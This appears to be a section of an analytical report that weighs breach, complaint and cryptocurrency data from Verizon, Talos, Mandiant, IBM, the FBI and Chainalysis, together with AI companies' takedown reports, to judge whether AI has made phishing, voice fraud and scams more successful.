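The data in that edition run from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, according to its account of its methods, though its introduction gives the period less exactly as October 2024 to November 2025. The data end almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but they predate the latest frontier models, as Verizon notes in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

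### Verizon's inference from a flat share

Phishing was the initial access vector in 16% of breaches in the 2026 edition, the same share as the year before. The share that began with software flaws rose from 20% to 31%, making them the most common way in. Attackers whose accounts Anthropic had banned sought AI help with phishing more often than with any other method of initial access. But phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in several years, so Verizon inferred that this help may not be raising attackers' success rate against organisations.

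Verizon suggests that AI may help less experienced groups write better English, but that this may not be enough to deceive more people. It adds that fraud against individuals may have become more successful, which its data couldn't show because the report doesn't cover such fraud.

The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. The 16% isn't a success rate, because calculating one would require a count of failed attempts. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against a similar mistake. Ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data for ransom, appeared in 48% of the breaches, but that doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. The percentage covers only organisations that had a breach that was detected and reported.

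Phishing's share of breaches can also stay flat while the number of phishing breaches grows. Suppose 1,000 breaches in one year include 160 that began with phishing, 200 with software flaws and 640 with something else. If breaches from software flaws grow to 31% of the next year's total while the other two counts stay the same, phishing's share falls to about 14%. For its share to stay at 16%, phishing would have to grow from 160 breaches to 193, a rise of 21%.

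That calculation assumes that the number of breaches through other routes held steady, and it may not have. Credential abuse fell from 22% of Verizon's breaches to 13%, although about three points of the fall came from a decision to start tracking pretexting as a separate route. If breaches through other routes fell from 640 to 530 while those through software flaws rose to 310, the total would still be 1,000 and phishing would still account for 160. The shares would be the same in this case as with the 21% rise, so they can't show which happened.

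AI might be helping to keep phishing's share of breaches flat by also increasing breaches through other routes. According to Verizon's press release, attackers are using AI to exploit known software flaws sooner. If AI increased breaches through phishing and every other route by 30%, phishing's share wouldn't change.

### From shares to counts

The number of phishing breaches in Verizon's data did rise. The table combines figures from the two editions with the earlier edition's total, which comes from a press release (Verizon, 2025). Figures marked ≈ are a percentage multiplied by the number of breaches with a known initial access vector.

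| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breaches | 12,195 | More than 22,000 |
| Breaches in the ranking of vectors | 9,891 | 19,905 |
| Began with phishing | 16% (≈1,580) | 16% (≈3,180) |
| Began with a software flaw | 20% (≈1,980) | 31% (≈6,170) |
| Began with credential abuse | 22% (≈2,180) | 13% (≈2,590) |

Verizon collected far more records, so nearly every count rose. Phishing breaches doubled, and credential abuse rose by about 19% even though its share fell steeply. The doubling in phishing breaches is therefore not strong evidence against Verizon's inference.

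Verizon gained contributors for the 2026 edition and expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. For the 2025 edition, it had deliberately used only a sample of the ransomware cases in which gangs publicly named their victims, so that these easily collected cases wouldn't overwhelm the report.

Verizon's breach count rises when it gains contributors, just as an email filter company's count rises when it gains customers. The filter company can correct for this by dividing by the amount of email it screened, but Verizon can't make a similar correction because nobody knows how many organisations its contributors cover in total.

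Changes in the mix of contributors can also alter the shares. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), 22% of breaches in education and 20% in finance began with phishing, but only 14% in healthcare and 13% in manufacturing. If a dataset contains 1,000 breaches at schools and 1,000 at manufacturers, phishing accounts for 17.5% of them. If a new contributor adds 2,000 more breaches at manufacturers, the share drops to about 15%, even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

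The bulk collection of extortion cases could have had a larger effect. A single campaign that exploits one software flaw can produce hundreds of victims, each of whom adds to the total without adding to the phishing count. If Verizon had collected its data the same way both years, phishing's share might have risen, but it might also have fallen, since some of the extra cases could have begun with a phishing email. Neither the doubling of the count nor the flat share therefore shows whether risk changed.

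### How much AI could change the total

Even with perfect data, a real improvement in AI-written phishing could be hard to see, because human-written messages dilute it. Suppose attackers deliver n messages, and a share s of them succeed when people write them all. Now AI writes a fraction a of the messages, and those succeed r times as often. The human-written messages produce (1 − a)ns successes and the AI-written ones produce anrs. Adding the two gives

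successes = ns[1 + a(r − 1)]

Without AI there would have been ns successes, so overall success changes by a factor of 1 + a(r − 1).

If a = 0.14, the minimum AI share that Hao and colleagues estimated for BEC, and AI makes a message 50% more likely to succeed, the factor is 1 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 1.07. This substantial advantage for each AI-written message raises the total by only 7%.

If a = 0.5, which is close to the estimate for spam, and r = 4.5, the ratio between the click rates of 54% and 12% in the experiment on 101 volunteers, the number of successful attacks grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75.

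The next table shows how such changes would affect phishing's share of breaches if that share started at 16% and the number of other breaches stayed constant.

| AI share of messages (a) | Success relative to human-written (r) | Change in successful phishing | Phishing's share of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.5 | +7% | 16.9% |
| 14% | 4.5 | +49% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 1.5 | +25% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 4.5 | +175% | 34.4% |

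An analyst would easily miss the change in the top row. With samples as large as Verizon's, chance alone can move the difference between two years' shares by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction. Verizon's figures for phishing in the earlier year also differ by a point, with "around 15%" in the text of the 2025 edition and 16% in the 2026 edition. By contrast, a jump to 34% would have been the report's main finding.

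The AI share of the relevant emails may be lower than 14%. DomainTools (2025) gives a figure of 10% for malicious email in general. At that share, even if AI doubled the success rate of those emails (r = 2), total successes would rise by only 10%.

### What the flat share rules out

Two popular claims are hard to reconcile with Verizon's data if both are taken literally. KnowBe4 estimates that about 82% of phishing emails use AI, and many accounts imply that AI makes an email 4.5 times as effective. Together, these figures would multiply successful phishing by almost 3.9 and raise its share of breaches to about 42%, but Verizon's data show no such increase.

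The formula also gives an upper limit on r. Suppose phishing's true share of breaches rose by no more than one point, from 16% to 17%. If breaches through other routes stayed constant, successful phishing grew by at most about 7.5%. The highest possible r would then be 1.15 if AI wrote 50% of phishing emails, or 1.54 if it wrote 14%. The data are therefore consistent with a real advantage for AI if it writes only a minority of phishing emails.

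These limits depend heavily on how the number of other breaches changed. If it grew by 20%, the highest possible r would be about 1.6 with an AI share of 50%, and about 3.1 with a share of 14%. But a 2.75-fold increase in successful phishing would fit the data only if all other breaches had grown about 2.6-fold. That seems unlikely, but Verizon's data can't exclude it, since they don't measure the total number of breaches worldwide.

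The calculation also needs a baseline from before attackers used AI. Suppose AI wrote 40% of messages in one year and 50% in the next, and r stayed at 4.5. Success would already have been 2.4 times its pre-AI level in the first year, and would rise by only another 15% in the second. Comparing two recent editions would therefore miss most of the effect. Verizon's statement that phishing's share has barely moved over several years is more informative than the match between the last two editions.

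Another assumption is that attackers delivered the same number of messages and that defences stayed the same. If filters and login checks had cut the success rate of phishing messages by 64%, they would have cancelled a 2.75-fold gain from AI. The breach count would be flat even though the uplift was large, because without AI the number of successful attacks would have fallen by 64%. A cut that large is implausible over a few years, but a smaller improvement in defences could easily cancel a 7% gain.

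The figure of 4.5 for r is based on clicks, while Verizon counts breaches. If clicks on AI-written emails lead to breaches less often than clicks on other emails do, r will be lower for breaches than for clicks.

Finally, neither value of a was measured on the phishing emails that cause breaches. Hao and colleagues' 14% is for BEC, which often involves no breach in Verizon's sense, and their 51% is for spam in general. The AI share of breach-causing phishing emails could lie between the two figures or outside them. The flat share is evidence against a several-fold rise in successful phishing against organisations, unless defences improved or other breaches multiplied at a similar pace. It is compatible with a small rise, and it doesn't measure fraud against individuals or the hours that attackers saved.

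### Why Cisco Talos ranks phishing first

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, publishes quarterly summaries of the incidents its responders handle. Its *IR trends Q1 2026* (2026) roughly reverses Verizon's ranking of how attackers get in. Phishing came first, with 35% of the cases whose starting point was known, while exploited applications accounted for 18%.

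Timing explains part of the difference, since Verizon's data ended two months before the quarter began. Talos's own figures also vary widely, as the table shows. A dash means the summary gave a rank instead of a figure, or neither.

| Quarter | Phishing | Exploited public-facing applications |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Half | – |
| Q2 2025 | – (ranked first) | Under 10% |
| Q3 2025 | – | Over 60% |
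| Q4 2025 | – (ranked second) | Nearly 40% |
| Q1 2026 | 35% | 18% |
| Q2 2026 | Over half | – |
| Q3 2026 | Just over a third | A third |

The phishing figure for early 2025 comes from Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q1 2025* (2025), which describes it as a vast increase on previous quarters. Two quarters later, exploited applications had overtaken phishing, mainly because of one set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software, according to Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q3 2025* (2025). They still ranked first in Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q4 2025*, when attackers were also exploiting flaws in Oracle's business software. Phishing returned to the top once organisations had patched SharePoint. An analyst who saw only the first-quarter summary might have credited AI with the initial increase.

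Phishing's share can fall and recover in this way even if the number of phishing cases never changes. If responders handle 10 phishing cases and 10 others in a quarter, phishing accounts for 50% of the total. If they handle the same numbers the next quarter, plus 20 cases caused by a new software flaw, phishing's share falls to 25%.

The number of cases is also small. The summary for the first quarter of 2026 lists four intrusions through valid accounts and three through exploited applications. If these correspond to the 24% and 18% it reports for the two routes, Talos identified the entry point in about 17 cases, about six of which were phishing. Treated as a random sample, six cases out of 17 give a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 59%. That range includes both phishing's share of a half in early 2025 and its share of a third in late 2026, so chance could explain most of the change.

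The rise to over half in the second quarter of 2026 also has a more specific explanation: attackers who get past the second login check turn more stolen passwords into intrusions, however well they write. In Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026), many of the phishing cases involved ways around that check, such as the kind of session theft that Tycoon2FA offered. The share of all cases with some abuse of authentication rose from 35% to 65% in the same quarter. In several cases, responders could not tell how the intruder got in because logs were missing. If some routes leave fewer traces than others, the ranking will understate them.

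By the third quarter, phishing and exploited applications were almost level. Phishing's total that quarter seems to include phone calls, since *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes callers who posed as the IT help desk and persuaded employees to allow remote access. Verizon would code such a call as pretexting. Adding Verizon's 6% for pretexting to its 16% for phishing gives 22%, which is a closer comparison with Talos's phishing figure.

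Talos also reported that attackers in one of its phishing cases from early 2026 had used Softr, an AI tool that builds web applications from written instructions, to make a fake Outlook login page aimed at a public-sector organisation. Talos had not documented a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign before, but it judged with moderate confidence that criminals had been misusing Softr since May 2023. Its responders may well have handled earlier cases without recognising the tool. The case shows that attackers used AI, but not whether AI made the attack more effective.

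### Mandiant's falling share

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, reports the lowest figure for email. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), drawing on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, gives the share of intrusions that began with email phishing as 22% in 2022, 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. These are again shares of the cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker got in.

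The AI share of malicious email rose over the same years. If the number of email phishing cases had stayed constant while their share fell from 22% to 6%, all other cases would have had to increase more than fourfold. It is more likely that email phishing became less important among the intrusions Mandiant investigates. This is evidence against a large AI effect on these victims, but not on organisations in general, because Mandiant's statistics cover targeted attacks, and a company that quickly resets one employee's stolen password has little reason to hire outside investigators.

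Some of the fall may also come from a change in categories. For its 2026 edition, Mandiant began separating email phishing from attacks in which a live person steers the conversation. Voice phishing accounted for 11% of intrusions in 2025, second to software flaws at 32%. Email and voice phishing together accounted for 17%, close to Verizon's figure for phishing alone and somewhat below its 22% for phishing and pretexting.

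Other categories can include intrusions that began with a phishing email. Mandiant records "prior compromise" when one group of attackers uses a foothold that another group established, and "stolen credentials" when the first sign of trouble is a login with a valid password. These categories made up 10% and 9% of intrusions. If half of the intrusions in each began with a phishing email that investigators never saw, email phishing's true share would be 15.5% rather than 6%.

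The type of victim also matters. In Mandiant's investigations of attacks on cloud services, email phishing accounted for 15% and software flaws for 6%, according to SecurityWeek. In a different set of cases from the same year, Mandiant found that email phishing was far less common than software flaws.

Mandiant reports that attackers increasingly use language models, especially in the early stages of an attack, but it doesn't regard the breaches of 2025 as the direct result of AI. It attributes the vast majority of intrusions to human and systemic failures. This judgement comes from people who saw the evidence, but a human failure can also involve AI. If an employee gives a password to a fraudster who used a model to write the email, AI may have contributed to the breach.

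### IBM's ranking and its AI category

AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*, a summary from two accounting bodies, reports that phishing also ranked first in the 2025 edition of IBM's yearly study of breach costs. It replaced stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, followed closely by supplier compromise. Only 51% of the breaches IBM studied were malicious attacks. Human error caused 26% and IT failures 23%, while Verizon leaves accidents out of its ranking.

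Phishing's rank also depends on how finely the analyst divides the other categories. Verizon counts an intrusion through a flaw in a supplier's software as exploitation of a software flaw. If IBM counts some of these cases as supplier compromise instead, it splits Verizon's largest category in two, and phishing can rank first without being any more common. IBM's result is therefore compatible with Verizon's, and phishing's first place doesn't show whether it has become more successful.

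IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) also treats AI-driven attacks as a separate topic. Counting breaches that involved AI is a better guide to whether more attacks succeed than counting phishing attempts. But like the FBI's count of AI-related complaints, it measures how often attackers used AI, not how many more attacks succeeded because of it. Suppose attackers used AI in 200 of 1,000 breaches, and 190 of those would have happened anyway. AI would be involved in 20% of the breaches but responsible for only 1%.

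## Phone calls, cloned voices and losses reported by victims

Email filters and breach datasets can both miss phone fraud. A call doesn't pass through an email filter, and a victim who sends money to a caller may disclose no data, in which case the fraud isn't a breach by Verizon's definition. AI also lets phone fraudsters copy a particular person's voice, which they couldn't do with a template or a translator.

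### Malicious calls through Microsoft Teams

Voice phishing through Teams, Microsoft's program for workplace chat and calls, grew faster than any other threat the company tracked in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of June, attackers were attempting nearly ten times as many calls a week as in mid-2025.

Verizon describes a common form of Teams attack. The attacker signs an employee up for so many mailing lists that junk fills her inbox. Someone claiming to be from the help desk then contacts her through Teams and offers to fix the problem if she shares control of her computer. Security software has little to detect, because the attacker uses no malicious code at this stage and usually takes control with a tool that the company already allows.

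Most of the tenfold increase came before 2026. Microsoft puts the rise since January at roughly 80%, which means calls were already at about 5.5 times their mid-2025 level when the year began. Microsoft's description of its chart gives a steeper rise, from around 2,000 calls a week in early January to nearly 10,000 at the end of June. A quiet first week after the holidays might explain the difference. Microsoft also counted 2.4 billion phishing emails in June, which is more than 50,000 for every call, even at 10,000 calls a week.

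Better detection could account for part of the growth. When Microsoft (2026) announced new protections for Teams at that year's RSA security conference, it conceded that security teams hadn't had the same level of coverage for Teams calls. Attempts have probably also grown faster than conversations, since a growing share of calls go unanswered, end quickly or meet a refusal. If attempts rise tenfold while the share that leads to a conversation halves, attackers hold five times as many conversations. Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report* separately measures the share of voice phishing attacks that keep the victim on the line long enough for the deception to begin. Like a click rate, this measure doesn't show how many victims go on to hand anything over.

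Microsoft's account of the Teams calls doesn't mention synthetic voices. The calls cluster between 14:00 and 20:00 UTC from Monday to Friday (10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York in summer) and almost stop at weekends. This pattern would fit either human callers working office hours or software calling when people are at their desks to answer.

The roles that attackers impersonate are more informative. On Teams, they mostly pose as technical support and have rarely posed as executives or finance staff in recent months. An employee doesn't know what a stranger from the help desk should sound like, so a cloned voice wouldn't make the attacker more convincing. AI could still help in other ways, such as hiding an accent or running the whole conversation, but the Teams data contain no sign of either.

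Microsoft's *Help on the line* (2026) describes a case in which a caller posing as IT support failed with two employees before persuading a third. Microsoft calls the intrusion "human-operated", its term for attacks that a person directs step by step, as opposed to malware that spreads by itself. The term therefore doesn't establish whether the caller's voice was natural or synthetic.

### Pretexting, simulated attacks and breach costs

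Verizon classes voice phishing as pretexting, which was the way in for 6% of the breaches in its 2026 report. One passage describes this share as roughly the same as a year earlier, within statistical error, while another describes a substantial increase. Both could be true if the second refers to the number of cases, because the number of breaches in Verizon's dataset grew by about 80%. The report lists pretexting separately for the first time because several prominent ransomware attacks began with it.

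The 6% covers more than phone calls, because pretexting can also happen over email or text message. Many phone frauds also start with an email. About 5% of the attacks that email filters blocked in Verizon's data included a request to call a number.

News reports often cite another Verizon finding, that attacks through phones have a 40% higher click rate than attacks by email. The figure comes from simulations that companies run on their own staff. In the median email campaign, 1.4% of recipients fell for the test, compared with close to 2% in the median campaign by voice, text message or similar means. The difference is about six more people in every thousand.

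Verizon had results from 8,395 email campaigns but only 35 phone campaigns, and it warns readers about the small sample. With 35 campaigns, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 12th-lowest result to the 24th-lowest, so the phone's true advantage over email could be much larger than 40% or close to zero. Few companies test their staff by phone, and those that do may differ from the rest. Verizon also doesn't separate synthetic voices from human ones, so even a precise figure would compare phone with email without isolating the effect of AI.

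IBM's 2026 study of breach costs, which covers 602 organisations, puts the average cost of a phishing attack at $5.29 million, but this figure almost certainly includes email phishing, so it can't show what a phone attack costs. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives it as the cost of "voice and SMS phishing", which it says attackers used in 17% of attacks. But Fortra (2026), a security company, describes the category as phishing "including voice and SMS phishing", and the phrase also appears in IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026). Social engineering such as impersonating help-desk staff, which is closer to voice phishing, accounted for 13% of attacks and cost $5.23 million on average, only 5% more than the average for all breaches.

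IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) also puts the cost of attacks that used AI at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general. (Security Management mistakenly gives the $6 million as the average for all breaches.) AI may not be the cause of the difference. Financial and energy companies made up 62% of the targets of AI-driven attacks, and breaches in those industries may cost more whatever tools the attacker used. Expensive breaches also get longer investigations, which are more likely to turn up evidence of AI. In Britain, 22% of organisations reported AI-generated attacks, yet the average cost of a breach fell to £3.13 million, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026).

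### Cloned voices and human callers

The best-known fraud with synthetic voices and faces took place at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024, an employee there received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee set these doubts aside after a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. Hong Kong police concluded that everybody else in the meeting was fake. They believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people and used AI to add voices.

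The fake video meeting is unusually good evidence of AI use, because no human mimic could have imitated the faces of several colleagues. It is also fairly good evidence of uplift, because the written message had made the employee suspicious and the fraud might well have failed without the meeting.

A voice on the phone is much harder to classify. In a "distress" scam, the caller pretends to be a relative who urgently needs money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes the use of voice cloning in these scams and gives losses of over $5 million in 2025. But fraudsters made such calls long before voice cloning existed, and a frightened person on a bad line may mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's. Finding the real relative safe proves only that the caller was an impostor. To establish that the voice was cloned, investigators would need a recording, the fraudster's software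 or a confession.

Video offers more signs of manipulation than a voice call. The FBI reports that in some fraudulent job interviews, the applicant's lips didn't match the words, or a cough came without the matching movement. Such faults suggest manipulation, but a poor connection can also put sound and picture out of sync, and better software leaves fewer faults.

Investigators have identified people behind some of the most damaging phone frauds. Scattered Spider, a loose group made up largely of young English speakers, phoned companies' help desks and talked staff into resetting employees' passwords. American and British police have since arrested several suspected members. A help-desk worker who has never met an employee can't tell whether the voice is right, so a fluent caller with a few personal details doesn't need to clone it. The arrests don't rule out voice cloning on some calls,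 but they show that the group had people who could do the talking themselves.

Human labour is even better documented in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminal organisations force trafficked people to defraud strangers, mostly by message. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found a ransom that one captive had paid to get out of KK Park, a compound in Myanmar. Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* that the money went to a wallet that also received hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds. This links the captive workers directly to the victims' losses. The workers may also use chatbots, and OpenAI has banned accounts belonging to scam networks.

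### What victims reported to the FBI

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The 22,364 complaints that referred to AI accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the losses. The table compares these complaints with the total for the main types of fraud.

| Type | All complaints | All losses | AI-labelled complaints | AI-labelled losses | AI share of losses |
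|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| BEC | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | 803 | $10 million | 4.8% |
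| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893 million | 4.3% |

The shares by type are approximate because the FBI's breakdown covers only 13,496 of the AI-labelled complaints and about $799 million of their losses. If the remaining $95 million were all BEC losses, AI's share of BEC losses would be about 4% instead of 1%.

The FBI also records each complaint under only one type. If a fraudster phishes a password and uses the account to redirect a company's payment, the FBI may record the whole loss as BEC. This is one reason phishing losses look small in this table. The FBI's phishing category is also broader than most, because it includes text messages and phone calls.

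AI-labelled complaints have an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from differences in the type of fraud. Investment fraud, where individual losses are large, accounts for 71% of AI-labelled losses but 41% of losses overall. Within investment fraud, AI-labelled complaints have an average loss of about $145,000, 22% more than the $118,500 for the whole category.

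Reported losses were growing quickly before language models became popular, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. By 2025 they had doubled again to $20.9 billion, growing about 27% a year. The average yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger in the later period, $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion. The totals therefore don't show an obvious break after ChatGPT, though growth might have slowed more without AI.

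Phishing losses, however, tripled from a little over $70 million in 2024 to $216 million in 2025, while the number of complaints fell by 1%. More convincing phishing could have caused this, but so could a few very large thefts or a change in how the FBI sorts complaints. AI-labelled complaints account for only $10 million of the 2025 total. Older people also filed a larger share of the complaints. The number from people aged 60 or over doubled to about 48,000, and their losses rose by $57 million, nearly 40% of the whole increase.

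### When a victim mentions AI

The FBI applies its AI label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This definition doesn't require evidence that the fraudster used AI. Suppose a man loses his savings on a fake trading site that promised profits from an "AI trading bot". His complaint refers to AI, so it fits the definition, even if the site had no AI and a person wrote every message he received. Such complaints could partly explain why investment fraud dominates the AI-labelled losses. Victims may also blame AI because being fooled by it is less embarrassing than falling for an ordinary lie.

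The opposite error is probably much more common in BEC. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI wrote at least 14% of the BEC emails in their data. If the same share applied to the BEC frauds that victims reported to the FBI, almost 3,500 of them would have involved AI text. Only 135 of the complaints mention AI, about 4% of that estimate. The emails that succeed may differ from those that filters catch, but a clerk who pays a false invoice has no reliable way to tell whether a model wrote the email. A strange voice or a flickering face is easier to notice, so complaints will tend to overrepresent cloned voices and video relative to text.

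About 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 or over refer to AI, compared with 2.4% of other complaints. Older people may encounter AI less often, or they may be less likely to suspect or report it.

An invented example shows how the two errors combine. Suppose fraudsters used AI in 300 of 1,000 frauds, and victims mentioned it in 10% of those cases and wrongly mentioned it in 2% of the other 700. The FBI would receive 30 correct mentions and 14 false ones. Only 4.4% of complaints would mention AI, although 30% of the frauds involved it, and about a third of those mentions would be wrong. But the FBI would also receive 44 mentions if none of the 1,000 frauds involved AI and victims wrongly mentioned it in 4.4% of them, so it couldn't tell from the count alone which case was true.

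Victims reported $632 million in investment losses linked to AI, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The FBI concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap isn't evidence for it, because it would be just as wide if fraudsters had used no AI in the other cases. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure probably understates losses in which AI played any part, but it isn't a true minimum because some of the references to AI may be mistaken. It could easily overstate uplift.

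Many victims never report the fraud, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many. Underreporting lowers the dollar totals, but it distorts AI's share only if victims of AI-assisted fraud report more or less often than other victims. A parent who has heard a perfect copy of her daughter's voice may be more willing to tell the police than someone who fell for a clumsy email. But the best imitations may also leave more victims unaware of the fraud, and those victims won't report it.

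### Do scammers who buy AI tools earn more?

Cryptocurrency payments allow a comparison that doesn't depend on what victims noticed. Scammers often pay their suppliers in cryptocurrency, and the blockchain, a public ledger, records those transactions. Chainalysis looked for scams whose wallets had visible links to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Burns Koven told the Senate committee that those scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without such a link.

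| | Link to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven infers that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures offer little support for the second claim. Daily revenue divided by daily transfers is about $138 per transfer for the scams with AI links and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but it suggests that the scams with AI links received far more payments of about the same size. More persuasive scammers might win over more victims without getting larger sums from each, but simply contacting more people could produce the same figures.

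Larger operations may also just buy more of everything. Suppose AI tools have no effect on earnings, and there are 100 large scams that earn $5 million each and 900 small ones that earn $400,000 each. Half of the large scams and 5% of the small ones buy from an AI vendor. The 95 buyers, 50 large and 45 small, then earn about $2.8 million on average, while the other 905 scams average about $650,000. The buyers earn 4.3 times as much, almost the same ratio that Chainalysis found.

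Chainalysis's results for other tools make this explanation more plausible. Scams that used phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Renting a kit is unlikely to raise a scammer's earnings from $1,000 to $688,000, so the multiples probably reflect the size of the operations that buy these tools. Differences in size could also explain the much smaller ratio of 4.5.

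The way Chainalysis finds the links could also inflate the ratio. An operation with nine times as many transfers gives analysts more to trace, so they may be more likely to discover its payment to an AI vendor. But Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, and others may use free ones. Those scams are counted as having no link, which would make any real advantage of AI look smaller.

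Chainalysis compared different operations, although The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* summarises the comparison as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". To measure the tools' effect, Chainalysis would have to follow each scam before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare the change with that of similar scams that didn't buy from one.

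Scammers' total revenue is hard to reconcile with a large and widespread gain from AI. Scammers received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach about $17 billion, an increase of no more than about 40% over the period. If AI multiplied a scam's revenue by 4.5 and nothing else had changed, adoption by 12% of otherwise average scams would account for all of that growth (1 + 0.12 × 3.5 = 1.42).

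The Next Web also argues that, with AI, staffing no longer limits how many victims a network can work on at once. Chainalysis's own data suggest that takings still depend on people coming to work. Takings from "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends the victim over weeks before proposing a fake investment, have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday since about 2022. Chainalysis itself uses the drop as evidence that the scammers are in East and Southeast Asia.

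## What AI companies and threat analysts report about attackers' use of AI

A payment to an AI vendor shows that a scammer bought a tool, but not how he used it. Investigators at the companies that run AI models can read users' requests and the model's answers, and can often tell which accounts are linked. When these companies ban users for misuse, they sometimes publish a takedown report, which describes who the users seemed to be and what they did.

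### How a takedown report arises

AI companies usually open a case after their automated safeguards detect signs of misuse in requests or another company passes on a lead. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a tip from WhatsApp. Occasionally, investigators receive the scam messages themselves. One Cambodian network sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including one belonging to an OpenAI investigator.

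Investigators then look at what else the account has done, because one request seldom shows whether the user is malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or criminal, such as translating a text or building a website. A request to write an email giving a customer new bank details is in this zone, since real suppliers send such emails too. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns across many requests.

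If the investigators find misuse, the company bans the accounts and may share technical details with other companies or the police. It then chooses which cases to publish. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month.

Some kinds of misuse are much more likely than others to get through all these steps. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a model to write malware and 9,000 use it to write phishing emails. Malware is easier to recognise, so the company catches and bans 30% of the malware writers (300) and 1% of the phishers (90). Phishing then makes up 23% of the bans, although 90% of the attackers were using the model for it.

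A company's choice of cases can further distort how common fraud appears. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two propaganda campaigns, one against American data centres and the other linked to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. It contains no phishing or scam cases, while the report of 31 July is entirely about a scam network. A monthly count of cases would show fraud disappearing and then returning, even though only OpenAI's choice of topic had changed.

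### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, avoid some of these problems by coding all 832 accounts in their sample, which Anthropic had banned, the same way. They summarized each account's activity, picked out the techniques mentioned in the summary and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, an average of about 17 per account.

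Guru and colleagues studied only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned over the year, choosing those that had broken the rules on cyber activity and had enough detail to map. About 67% of these users had sought help with malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software. Someone who wanted only a convincing email would not have needed Claude Code and would have left little to map. The sample therefore probably contains few ordinary phishers, and it may omit fraudsters whom Anthropic banned under other rules.

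Guru and colleagues report that phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, but they don't specify whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Verizon's version of the data, described below, implies about 370 phishing observations. If these fell by 8.6% between two equally large groups of accounts, the count went from about 193 to 177. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than a third of the time. A fall of 8.6 percentage points in the share of accounts that asked about phishing would be harder to attribute to chance.

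Even if phishing's share of the bans in the sample really fell, attackers may not have lost interest in AI-written phishing. Anthropic's safeguards may have become better at detecting intruders who were already inside a network, which would lower phishing's share. Phishers may also have moved to other models.

### Verizon's 44%

Anthropic gave Verizon the first eleven months of the data, covering 793 attackers. Verizon counted 837 techniques in it for getting into an organisation. Phishing accounted for 44% of them and exploiting software flaws for 32%.

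Phishing made up 44% of the help with initial access that banned Claude users sought. Verizon's figure doesn't measure AI's share of all phishing, because it excludes phishing by people who didn't use AI. It also doesn't measure the share of attackers who asked about phishing, because some of them sought help with more than one technique.

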